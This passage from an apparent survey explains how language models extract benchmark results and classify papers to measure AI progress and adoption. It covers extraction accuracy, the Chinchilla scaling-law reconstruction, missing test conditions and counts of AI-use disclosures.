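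- In 18 cases (31%), it confused the main results with material from the appendix.
- In 21 cases (36%), it missed the result altogether, often along with part of the benchmark's name.

Almost two thirds of these errors involved choosing the wrong number from several plausible ones. That choice can be difficult when a paper tests several configurations of one model, reprints results from earlier work, or uses nested table headers. The error counts have no separate categories for reprinted results or nested headers, so their share is unknown. Because the five papers were the worst cases, errors in the other 38 may have had a different mix of causes.

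Adding an example of a correctly processed paper to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's F1 for metrics by 7 points but lowered its F1 for complete records from 55.3% to 51.0%.

### New benchmarks and unfamiliar papers

To simulate the arrival of new benchmarks, Şahinuç and colleagues removed some names from the list of standard names and told the model to keep any name it couldn't match to the list. GPT-4 Turbo's F1 for complete records fell from 55.3% to 40.1%.

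Some errors came from matching a new name to an old one that looked similar. In one case a model filed results for the English part of CoNLL-2003 under the German part. The six-result paper mentioned earlier reported scores of 91.64 on English and 79.43 on German, so an error of this kind could shift a point on a trend line by about 12 percentage points. Models also had trouble with papers that named a collection of tests, such as GLUE, but not the individual tasks in it.

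In the hardest version, the model started with no list of leaderboards and built one as it went. GPT-4 Turbo found 81% of the leaderboards but placed only 59% of the papers on them, and only 46% of the results were both present and correct. With the full list, these figures were 100%, 70% and 52%.

The researchers then ran the pipeline without a list, which is closer to how a forecaster would use it. They tested it on 339 papers from a 2024 conference on language processing and 12 medical papers, and checked the 24 largest leaderboards by hand. Datasets and metrics were right in 92% of cases and tasks in 84%, but scores in only 48%.

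### Whether newer models have closed the gap

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and models have improved a great deal since, so its error rate is a poor guide to a 2026 model's. Current models can read a whole paper, so a pipeline largely no longer depends on a search to find the right passage. But the model still has to choose between similar numbers, and its input now always includes the appendix.

In *LAG* (also known as League), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented a system that builds a leaderboard for a research topic on request. It downloads the LaTeX source of recent papers on the topic and keeps the tables and experiment sections. A language model then sorts the tables into main results, tests of method variants, and others. From the main results, it extracts the metrics, results and experiment settings, such as model size and training strategy, for the five datasets that appear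 most often.

The settings matter because they record some of the test conditions that AxCell and SciLead left out. One sample leaderboard ranks methods for outlining the left atrium of the heart in medical scans. A method trained with labels on 10% of its scans scored 90.81 on Dice, a measure of overlap, and one trained with labels on 20% scored 89.73. Both appear on the same leaderboard, but a user can separate them because the record includes the share of labelled scans. The sample also has a gap where a paper reported a metric as "95HD" and the system searched for "HD".

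Wu and colleagues measured whether the papers fitted the topic, and found 70% precision and 68% recall for leaderboards of 20 entries. They also had language models grade the leaderboards from 1 to 5. The 20-entry leaderboards made with GPT-4o got 4.28 for coverage, 3.92 for recency and 4.21 for structure, compared with 4.72, 4.68 and 4.34 for leaderboards made by people. GPT-4o took about two minutes per leaderboard, and people took almost 19. The extracted scores were not compared with human labels, so a leaderboard could get high grades on all three criteria and still contain wrong scores.

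LAG shows that extraction became faster and covered more fields, but not that it became more accurate. To show the gap had closed, someone would have to run a 2025 or 2026 model on papers with complete human labels, like those in SciLead, and score the numbers separately from the names. The same applies to larger collections such as LLMEvalDB, which contains results from thousands of papers.

### Values that appear only in a figure

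These extractors work on text and tables. If a paper plots its results without printing the numbers, someone has to recover them from the chart, which is called digitisation. The two steps are calibrating the axes and finding the markers.

Calibration converts a position on the page into a value. It needs two positions on the axis, p1 and p2, with known values v1 and v2. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal factors, so the calculation uses the logarithms of the values:

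log10(v) = log10(v1) + (p − p1) / (p2 − p1) × (log10(v2) − log10(v1))

In the Chinchilla reconstruction described below, for example, the label for 10 billion parameters was at position 124.290 on the vertical axis and the label for 1 billion was at 221.707. The axis is logarithmic, so a marker at 173.0, halfway between them, represents a model with 3.2 billion parameters. Reading the axis as linear would give 5.5 billion, an error of 0.24 orders of magnitude.

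If a chart is stored as a vector graphic, as in many PDFs, a program can read each marker's coordinates and colour almost exactly from the drawing instructions. Image formats such as PNG and JPEG store only coloured pixels, so the program has to recognise the markers by shape or colour and estimate their centres, and it may count overlapping markers as one.

A quicker method is to upload the chart to a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, and ask for the values. The model returns numbers without the positions and calibration points needed to repeat the calculation, so a checker has to measure the chart again. Small misreadings matter more on logarithmic axes. If the axis covers four orders of magnitude, an error of 1% of its length changes the value by about 10%.

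General tests of chart understanding don't measure well how accurately a model reads values from a chart. A model can correctly identify which of two lines ends higher without being able to estimate the value at either end to within 10%. A useful test would use charts with known underlying data, include logarithmic axes and report by what factor each reading was off.

### Reconstructing the Chinchilla data

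The best-known digitisation in this field concerns a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter.

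One of their three methods fitted this equation:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms shrink as the model and the data grow, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly.

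*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed individual training runs from a scatter plot in the original paper, without using a language model, and fitted the equation again. The plot showed training compute on the horizontal axis, model size on the vertical axis and loss as marker colour. The Epoch AI team converted the PDF to SVG, a vector format that stores the drawing as text, and used a script to read the position and fill colour of each marker. The script then converted positions into compute and model size using the axis labels, and colours into loss using the scale printed beside the plot.

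The plot doesn't show the number of training tokens (D), but it can be calculated from training compute (C) and model size (N) as D = C / (6N). The result is an estimate, and an error in model size shifts it in the opposite direction. For example, a model size that is 10% too high makes the token count 9% too low and the ratio of tokens to parameters 17% too low.

The team recovered 245 runs. They left out five from the main fit because these had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. The remaining 240 gave different parameters from the original:

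| Parameter | Original fit | New fit | Standard error of the new fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and β are statistically significant, but the fivefold change in B isn't, because its standard error is so large. For a model with Chinchilla's size and data, the original parameters predict a loss of 1.92, which is 0.23 above the original estimate of the minimum, E. The new parameters predict a loss of 1.97, which is only 0.16 above the new estimate of E. A forecaster who used the original fit would therefore have expected almost 50% more improvement from further scaling.

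The fits also imply different ways to divide compute between model size and training data. The original parameter estimates imply that about 70 training tokens per model parameter is best, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, a ratio their other two methods supported. The new fit gives about 20, but this estimate is less certain for larger models. For training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the fit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40.

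### The narrow intervals and the original authors' answer

Hoffmann and colleagues also reported suspiciously little uncertainty. The best model size grows with compute as C^a, where a = β / (α + β). An a of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They put a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider with their 240 runs. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would have needed about 240 × 50², or 600,000 runs.

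After the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the original paper, explained what had gone wrong. The team had used an optimiser, a program that adjusts the parameters step by step and stops when the error hardly improves. They had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the optimiser stopped too early. The same thing happened in the repeated fits to resampled data that produced the interval. The parameters barely moved from their starting values, so the results looked much more consistent than they were.

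Rounding made the published equation even less accurate. The paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its LaTeX source give 0.2849. At 100 billion training tokens, this difference makes the equation's data term about 13% too high. Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding accounted for most of the poor fit, though the unrounded parameters still fitted significantly worse than their own. A tool that extracted 0.28 would be scored as correct by all the usual measures, even though predictions made with that value would be off.

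Other work had already relied on the original equation, and many of those results may need revision. In the web summary of *Chinchilla scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of how to trade off training costs against running costs, an estimate of the carbon footprint of training, and a widely read essay on whether developers would run out of text. They also list Epoch AI's own work, including an upper limit on the compute needed for models that could replace human researchers.

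### What the reconstruction lost

The reconstruction recovered 245 of more than 400 runs. The colour scale had only 256 steps, which limits the precision of each loss value to about 0.01, but that is small compared with the difference of 0.12 between the two estimates of E. The vertical axis was a bigger problem because it had no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues had to assume that the middle of each text label was level with the value it named.

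Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, tested that assumption by re-extracting the points directly from the PDF's drawing instructions. The compute values agreed to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The blogger first suspected his own mistake, then blamed the Epoch AI team's estimate of the label positions. His calibration used a dashed line that he took to mark 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu replied that the line was probably at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, and a second plot in the paper showed it at 39.554 billion. The blogger accepted that value.

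A 1% error in one reference value could become a 10% difference because both of his reference points were near the top of the axis, at 40 and 100 billion, and the line through them had to extend down to models hundreds of times smaller. With the wrong reference value, a 10-billion-parameter model comes out about 3% too large and a 100-million-parameter model about 9% too large. A person or program that calibrates an axis should therefore use reference points as far apart as possible.

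The mistake hardly affected the result. When Shape of Code fitted the equation to the differing model sizes, A rose from 514.0 to 548.5 and the two exponents stayed the same to two decimal places. The finding that the original fit was wrong holds whichever calibration is right.

Reading the sizes from a table would not have removed the uncertainty either. The original paper has a table of 50 models with their sizes and the dimensions of their components. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) calculated the sizes from the dimensions with a standard formula. All 50 results differed from the printed sizes, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A modified formula counts five blocks of parameters in part of the network where the standard one counts four. Its results matched the printed sizes for 44 of the 50 models.

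Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with all three sets of sizes, and each gave about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor left the exponent α almost unchanged, because A changed to compensate. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters changed α much more. Constants between minus 40 million and plus 40 million moved it from 0.199 to 0.481, since 40 million is nearly the entire size of the smallest model and a negligible part of the largest. Differences between papers in whether they count embeddings can cause this kind of error, even if an extractor copies every number correctly.

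## 2025: benchmark results extracted from thousands of papers

The pipeline behind SciLead had processed a few hundred papers. In February 2025, a team at Georgia Tech and the Hebrew University extended the approach to two years of AI papers on arXiv. *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* (Park, Kang et al., 2025) presents the resulting dataset, LLMEvalDB, which contains 18,127 records from 1,737 papers. In a small check, almost all the scores matched the papers. But many papers omit how the test was run, which makes it hard to tell which scores belong on the same trend line.

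### Building LLMEvalDB

LLMEvalDB covers four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each record has seven fields: dataset, subset, model, prompting method, number of worked examples in the prompt, metric and score. The subset can be any part of a dataset, such as a language pair or the test split. In one record, GPT-4 gets 95.0% on SVAMP, a set of maths word problems, with 12 worked examples.

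The pipeline has five steps:

1. **Collect the tables.** A program goes through the LaTeX sources of more than 300,000 papers from January 2023 to December 2024 and cuts out the tables.
2. **Filter them.** A keyword search keeps tables that contain words such as "gpt" or "gemini". Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, then removes those that don't present main benchmark results.
3. **Extract the records.** GPT-4o reads each remaining table and returns records for the four models only, which costs much less than extracting every row.
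4. **Fill the gaps from the text.** GPT-4o receives the records again, together with the relevant sections of the paper, and adds details that the table leaves out. It writes "xx" where it finds nothing.
5. **Normalise.** Fixed rules merge different spellings of a dataset's name and put most scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The team also tried language models for merging names, but they made too many mistakes.

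The last step also deletes records that have the same dataset, subset, number of examples, prompting method and metric but different scores. Some of these conflicts presumably come from extraction errors, but others could be real differences between test results, which a forecaster would want to see.

The run took one day and cost less than $500, or under 3 cents per record. Experts who were given a list of the right tables needed an average of 7 minutes and 50 seconds per table, or about 350 hours for all 2,694. Park and colleagues report a time saving of more than 93%. This compares 24 hours of computing with 350 hours of reading and excludes the time spent developing the pipeline.

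### The check on 40 records

Two doctoral students compared 40 records from different papers with the originals:

| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model | 100% |
| Metric | 100% |
| Score | 98.8% |
| Dataset | 95% |
| Number of examples | 95% |
| Prompting method | 86.3% |

Two readers each judged 40 records, which gave 80 judgements per field, so 98.8% means that one reader rejected one score. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be noticeably higher. There is no figure for how often all six fields in a record were right, but the separate rates imply 75% to 86%.

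The students also checked the subset field, but the results don't include it. The subset matters a great deal for benchmarks such as CoNLL-2003, which has English and German parts. Because the students started from records already in LLMEvalDB, they could measure precision but not how many results the pipeline missed.

GPT-4 Turbo's F1 of 69.3% for extracting scores on SciLead isn't comparable with LLMEvalDB's figure. F1 also penalizes missed results, and on SciLead the model had to choose each paper's best result, whereas LLMEvalDB takes every result for four named models. Much of the apparent improvement probably comes from LLMEvalDB's easier task.

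### Missing test conditions

The number of worked examples is missing from 9,081 records, half of LLMEvalDB. The prompting method is missing from 5,489 (30%) and the subset from 2,892 (16%). In the check, the students accepted an "xx" (missing value) only if the paper didn't give the information, so most of these gaps seem to come from the papers.

Park and colleagues suggest that a missing value usually means the authors used the default setup, but evaluators don't share a default. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running GPQA Diamond and found four different prompts. The default temperature was 0 in one, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth. LLMEvalDB has no fields for temperature, harness or exact model version.

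### Replicating a study of chain-of-thought prompting

To test whether the data were good enough for research, Park and colleagues repeated an analysis that Sprague and colleagues had done by hand in 2024. Sprague and colleagues had concluded that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning.

Park and colleagues looked for pairs of records from the same table that had the same model, dataset, subset, metric and number of examples, and differed only in the prompt. A person decided which prompt names meant chain-of-thought and which meant a direct question, and a program did the rest. This gave 553 comparisons for GPT-4, while the manual dataset had 168.

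Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by an average of 14.6 points in mathematics and 8.9 points in symbolic and algorithmic tasks. In the nine other categories, the average gain was between 0.8 and 5.4 points. Two of those gains, both for question answering, were statistically significant, but neither remained significant when the analysis included only peer-reviewed papers.

The replication therefore succeeded, but its success depended on how the team sorted the datasets. With ten broad categories, the benefit was clear for mathematics but not for reasoning. The gain in symbolic reasoning appeared after a language model re-sorted the datasets into Sprague and colleagues' narrower categories.

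### Why the method works within one table

A reported score can be thought of as a sum:

s = m + c + e

Here m is the effect of the model and prompt under study, c is the effect of all the other test conditions in that paper, and e is random noise. Two rows of the same table normally share c, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

(m1 + c) − (m2 + c) = m1 − m2

This works even if the paper doesn't mention the conditions. Some extraction errors cancel too. If GPT-4o attached the wrong dataset name to a whole table, the difference between two rows would still be right, though it might end up in the wrong category. Subtracting scores from two different papers leaves an unknown remainder, c1 − c2.

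The conditions cancel out only if they affect both rows equally. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for AI agents. Switching the harness from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one Claude Opus model and lowered that of another. Rows that authors reprint from earlier papers are also a problem, because they reflect the conditions used in those papers.

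A time trend compares models released years apart, which seldom appear in the same table, so their test conditions often differ. Evaluators learn to write better prompts and build better harnesses, so the test setup tends to raise scores more in later years. Random differences in conditions would only scatter the points around the trend line, but this steady improvement makes the line steeper. If models improve by 10 points a year and better test setups add another 3, the fitted line rises by 13 points a year, which is 30% too steep, even if every score is copied correctly.

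Forecasters can work around this by linking tables through the models they share. If one table compares models A and B, and another compares B and C, adding the two differences gives the gap between A and C without either paper's c. But each link adds noise, and the method needs many overlapping models. LLMEvalDB has only four models, released between March 2023 and May 2024. Forecasters would also have to look up the release dates separately. GPT-4 accounts for 69% of the records, and papers were still reporting results for it in December 2024, so using the paper's date could place its results 21 months too late.

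### Correct scores that disagree

Test conditions can change a score more than a year of progress would. Batzner and colleagues cite published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The evaluators used different evaluation harnesses.

Sometimes the same name even refers to different metrics. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and evaluators calculate it from the total loss divided by the length of the text. For the same predictions on the WikiText benchmark, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if the length is counted in tokens and 8.79 if it is counted in words. A table may list either number as "perplexity".

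Anthropic reported a score of 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond and Epoch AI reported 55%, so an extraction tool could copy either number and be marked correct. This gap is a harder case because its cause is still unknown. It is more than three times Epoch AI's 3-point margin, which matches one standard error for a test of that length.

Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings. It asks for step-by-step reasoning, gives no worked examples, leaves the system prompt empty and uses the default temperature of the developer's interface. It also gives no points for answers in the wrong format. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% for this reason, although random guessing would give 25%. Epoch AI doesn't claim that formatting explains the Claude result.

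Such a large gap seems unusual for GPQA. Epoch AI checked the best model from each of eight developers and found that the published score was higher than Epoch's for six models and lower for two. The differences ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. Each comparison could only have detected a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points, so the check would have missed a slight tendency to report high scores. It also didn't cover the Sonnet case, because the Anthropic model it included was Claude Opus 4.1. Still, a forecaster can probably mix published and independent GPQA scores without much harm, though doing so would be risky for agent benchmarks, where the harness matters far more.

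### Running the tests again

A direct solution is to ignore published scores and test all the models under the same conditions. Epoch AI does this for several benchmarks, usually running each model 16 times on GPQA Diamond and 8 times on a set of hard mathematics problems. It also shares its code and says it stores the prompt, response and score for every question, so that others can look for the cause of a discrepancy.

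Retesting has limits too. Epoch AI can't test models that their developers never released, such as Google's PaLM. When it ran the same open models through different hosting companies, every model's GPQA score varied by host. Some hosts returned empty or incomplete answers. One didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so a model performed the same at all three levels. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on an agent benchmark differed by 23 percentage points depending on which programming interface the tester used.

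Even a careful rerun of a benchmark can measure something different from the original. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and compared the results with the official records question by question. In one benchmark, following the same instructions led to a different selection of questions. In another, the Pythia models' official answers were empty and scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and slightly higher scores.

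Cost is another limit. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the tests in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the extra expense of agent benchmarks and reasoning models.

### Publishing results that programs can read

Nobody would have to extract scores from papers if evaluators published each score and its conditions in a standard format. Every Eval Ever, described by Batzner and colleagues, is the largest attempt at this so far. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026. Each result is stored in a JSON file that records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the metric means, including whether a higher score is better. Converters put the output of three common evaluation harnesses into this format, and contributors have added converters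 for public leaderboards.

By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, collected from 31 formats. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* gives a later total of about 229,000, almost 13 times the size of LLMEvalDB. The database keeps conflicting results, so it includes both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B with their sources.

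The records are far from complete, because only a few fields are compulsory. The table shows how often some of the others have an entry, averaged over the 31 formats:

| Field | Share with an entry |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Sample size for the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Service used to run the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
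| Maximum length of the answer | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |

The average weights small and large formats equally, which makes the data look better than they are. Of the individual results, 98% don't identify the service that ran the model.

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 results, most of them from the same database. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and independent evaluators had reported, the independent evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied 0.0%. Some settings may be missing because contributors copied only the scores, but the difference between the two groups suggests that developers won't report the settings without more pressure.

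The audit also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, so there was nothing to compare them with. Scores diverged by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but the rate was 52% (94 of 181) when Reuel and colleagues counted groups of results that shared a metric and came from more than one organisation. The 5% threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreement on small benchmarks is due to chance.

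Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started a similar scheme, Community Evals, in the same month. Developers store scores in files next to their models, and each benchmark's page collects them into a leaderboard. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026), the first benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and the system keeps a history of all changes. But developers can hide results for their own models, which could bias a trend upwards if they mainly hide low scores.

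These files require only the dataset, task and score, so a file that a program can read without error may still contain less information about the test than a good paper. The EvalEval Coalition has written a converter that adds a link to the full record in Every Eval Ever. It covers four benchmarks so far and also flags cases where the model's page already shows a different score.

### Using extracted results to test forecasts

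Extracted results can also be used to score forecasts of single experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict which of two research ideas will work better before anyone tries them, in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract ideas and results from conference papers, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. Like Park and colleagues, they only compared results from the same paper, because differences in settings could distort comparisons across papers.

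Students then checked the 1,585 pairs in the test set against the papers. The most common mistake was getting the metric's direction wrong, such as treating a higher perplexity as better, which could lead to the wrong winner even if every number had been copied correctly. For some metrics, the direction depends on the paper. A high attack success rate is good in a paper that proposes an attack but bad in one that proposes a defence. Over four rounds of checks on 400 pairs each, the share of labels that reviewers found to be wrong fell from 11% to 2.5%.

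Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas and let it search older papers. It predicted the winner in 77% of cases. Without the training, it did about as well as guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The system predicts only which idea wins, while forecasting a trend also requires predicting by how much and when.

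## 2025 and 2026: models classify documents to measure adoption over time

Language models can also sort documents into categories, such as papers that acknowledge help from AI and papers that don't. A forecaster then groups the documents by date and plots the share in each category. The curve shows how quickly a practice is spreading, and curves for earlier practices give a rough idea of when the next one could become standard.

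Each record needs only a category and a date, so there are fewer ways to copy something wrongly than with benchmark scores. But while a wrong compute figure moves one point on the chart, a program that wrongly adds 2% of all other documents to a category can nearly double the category's apparent size when it is still rare.

### How Epoch AI sorted models by number format

Shorter number formats speed up training but can make it unstable. FP32, the older standard, uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. BF16 is less precise than FP16 but covers a wider range of values.

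Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced how quickly developers moved from one format to the next. The study began with 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025. A Python script processed the documents for each model in four steps:

1. It collects the technical report and, if there is one, the code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. From the code it takes relevant files such as training scripts.
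2. It searches this material for keywords such as "fp16", "dtype" (data type) and "mixed_precision". It keeps 3,000 characters on each side of every match and merges passages that overlap.
3. It sends the passages to GPT-4.1, normally in one call per source. The model returns its findings as a field, a value and the supporting evidence, for example "training_precision" and "bf16" with the evidence for them.
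4. It sends all the findings for one AI model back to GPT-4.1, which weighs them and chooses a final label with citations. Technical reports take priority over code, because developers may change the code after release. GPT-4.1 can also answer that it found no information.

For the chart, Epoch AI merged "FP16" with "FP16 / Mixed", since mixed-precision training does most of its calculations in the lower-precision format. The final label comes from a short list, so the task is easier than extracting GPU counts, which can be any number.

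Epoch AI compared the script's output with 194 rows that people had labelled by hand, and the script was wrong in 8 of them (4.1%). The documentation for Epoch AI's database gives a slightly different figure, an error rate of 4% on 192 rows. With so few errors in the sample, the true rate could be from about 2% to 8%.

Most errors involved sources that didn't state the format clearly. A person could infer it from the hardware of the time or a software library's default setting, but GPT-4.1 sometimes chose the wrong format or gave a confident answer on weak evidence. In other cases, the sources disagreed and the label didn't reflect the uncertainty.

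Some of these errors could distort the curve in a consistent direction. If a developer updates the code after release, the new version will probably use a newer format, which makes adoption look earlier than it was. If GPT-4.1 guesses from what was usual at the time, it gives early and late adopters the same label as everyone else, which makes the change from one format to the next look more abrupt than it was.

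### The models without a label

The script found a format for 272 of the 837 models, about a third. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on its full database of more than 1,500 models from the same period, found a format for 570 and saw very similar trends. But the full database includes the notable models, and both analyses depend on what developers publish, so their agreement is weak evidence about the models that have no label.

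Many of those are recent, high-profile models whose developers published few training details. Epoch AI also observed that models that adopt a new format early tend to be among the largest, often in the top 10% by compute for their year. The data are therefore sparsest for the models most likely to have switched first.

Suppose developers release 100 models in a year. FP8 is used in 10 of the 20 largest and 4 of the other 80, so the true share is 14%. The script finds the number format for only 4 of the largest models, 2 of which use FP8, and for 40 of the others, 2 of which use FP8. The measured share is therefore 4 out of 44, or 9%, even though every label is correct.

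### From two past transitions to a date for FP8

FP16 and BF16 followed similar adoption paths. Developers began using each format in its first two years, used it in half of new models around the third year and made it the default within five. In May 2025, BF16 was near the end of this path and FP8 was just emerging. Epoch AI projects that FP8 could be the standard by around 2028 if it follows the same path, and 4-bit training might come next if developers can keep it stable.

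The projection relies on only two earlier transitions, both to 16-bit formats. It also depends on the year the FP8 cycle began. If the first large models to use FP8 are among those without a label, the cycle began earlier than the data show, and the projected date of 2028 could be too late. But rounding errors are larger with 8 bits than with 16, so developers might take longer to switch.

Hardware support, one condition for the change, has continued to grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 analysis in which the 8-bit computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. But developers can use the same chips for 16-bit training, and much of the 8-bit capacity may go to running finished models. A better test would be to apply Epoch AI's public script to models released since May 2025.

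### Counting papers that acknowledge AI

In 2026 Epoch AI published two counts of preprints that acknowledge using AI. The share of arXiv mathematics preprints that did so rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, 2026, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). Among biology preprints, 17% acknowledged using language models, close to the share that acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures (Abrishami, 2026, *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*).

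A count done by hand offers a partial check on the mathematics figure. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked at 152 new preprints from two fields of mathematics, posted between 14 and 18 September:

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

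Together, the last two rows show that 40% of papers acknowledge AI use, compared with Epoch AI's 25% in August. With 152 papers, the sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. De Bie counted a few weeks later, when the share may have risen, and covered only two fields. An automated count could also have missed some statements. Running both methods on the same papers would show how much each of these factors contributes to the difference.

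The share also depends on the definition. In De Bie's sample, 44% of papers have a statement about AI, 40% acknowledge using it and 35% used it for the mathematics. A keyword search for "AI" would give roughly the first figure, because it would include the six papers whose authors say they didn't use any. Epoch AI's figure is much lower, at 6%, because it covers only substantial contributions. A model needs a precise definition to tell those from minor help.

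Keyword lists also go out of date. Library Learning Space describes a study of 1,759 papers, published up to August 2024, that mentioned ChatGPT in their acknowledgments. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) says he used "GPT-5.6 Sol" for fact-checking. A search for "ChatGPT" would miss that disclosure. If authors switch to tools that aren't on the list, the measured share can fall even as more of them use AI.

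### Separating use from disclosure

A paper counts as acknowledging AI only if its authors used AI and also chose to say so:

share that acknowledges AI = share that uses AI × share of users who disclose it

How much of the rise from 4% to 25% came from more AI use and how much from more disclosure can't be determined from the two counts alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all mathematics papers had used AI in both April and August. The share of those papers that disclosed it would then have grown from 8% to 50%. If use had instead doubled from 25% to 50%, the share disclosing it would have roughly tripled, from 16% to 50%.

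Expectations about disclosure changed between April and August. In May, arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI-generated text with errors they haven't checked, according to The Insider (2026). In June, a group of mathematicians released the Leiden Declaration, which calls on researchers to disclose fully when they use AI tools, according to The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration. AI use probably grew as well, since AI systems solved several prominent mathematical problems during the year. How much each change contributed is unknown.

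De Bie's project shows how disclosure can grow without any change in use. For every paper in his sample, he emailed the authors to ask for a statement, and several promised to add one in their first revision. A program that reads a later version of a preprint instead of the first will date these added statements too early, as happened with revised results in Thompson and colleagues' data.

Journals have also put pressure on authors to disclose AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to classify the AI policies of 5,114 journals. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the labels, and people settled the disagreements. This check can't catch mistakes that both models make. Most disagreements were over policies whose text described them as "open" but also required disclosure. The researchers counted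 these as requiring disclosure. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, and by October nearly 800 more did. De Bie reports that Springer, a large academic publisher, will require AI statements in new submissions by the end of 2026.

The rules seem to have had little effect at first. He and Bu searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing. About two thirds of the 76 were in journals with an AI policy, roughly the same as the share of all journals that had one. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. The search covered only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so it would have missed statements elsewhere in a paper or in the journal's submission system.

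### Estimating use without relying on disclosure

Researchers can estimate AI use from the wording of papers. He and Bu estimated the proportion of AI-generated content across a large group of papers without classifying each one. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also analyzed papers in groups, using more than 1.1 million of them. For early 2025, He and Bu's estimate was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which puts AI content at roughly 17%. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that stigma may make authors reluctant to admit using AI.

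Another method gives a much higher figure for biomedicine. According to the Russian news report *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей к концу 2025 года написаны с участием ИИ* (iXBT, 2026), researchers tracked 379 words whose frequency jumped after ChatGPT appeared, including "delves" and "potential". They fitted a straight line to each word's frequency from 2018 to 2022, extended it to 2025 and treated use above that line as a sign of AI use. By this measure, 89% of open-access biomedical papers in December 2025 had traces of AI writing or editing.

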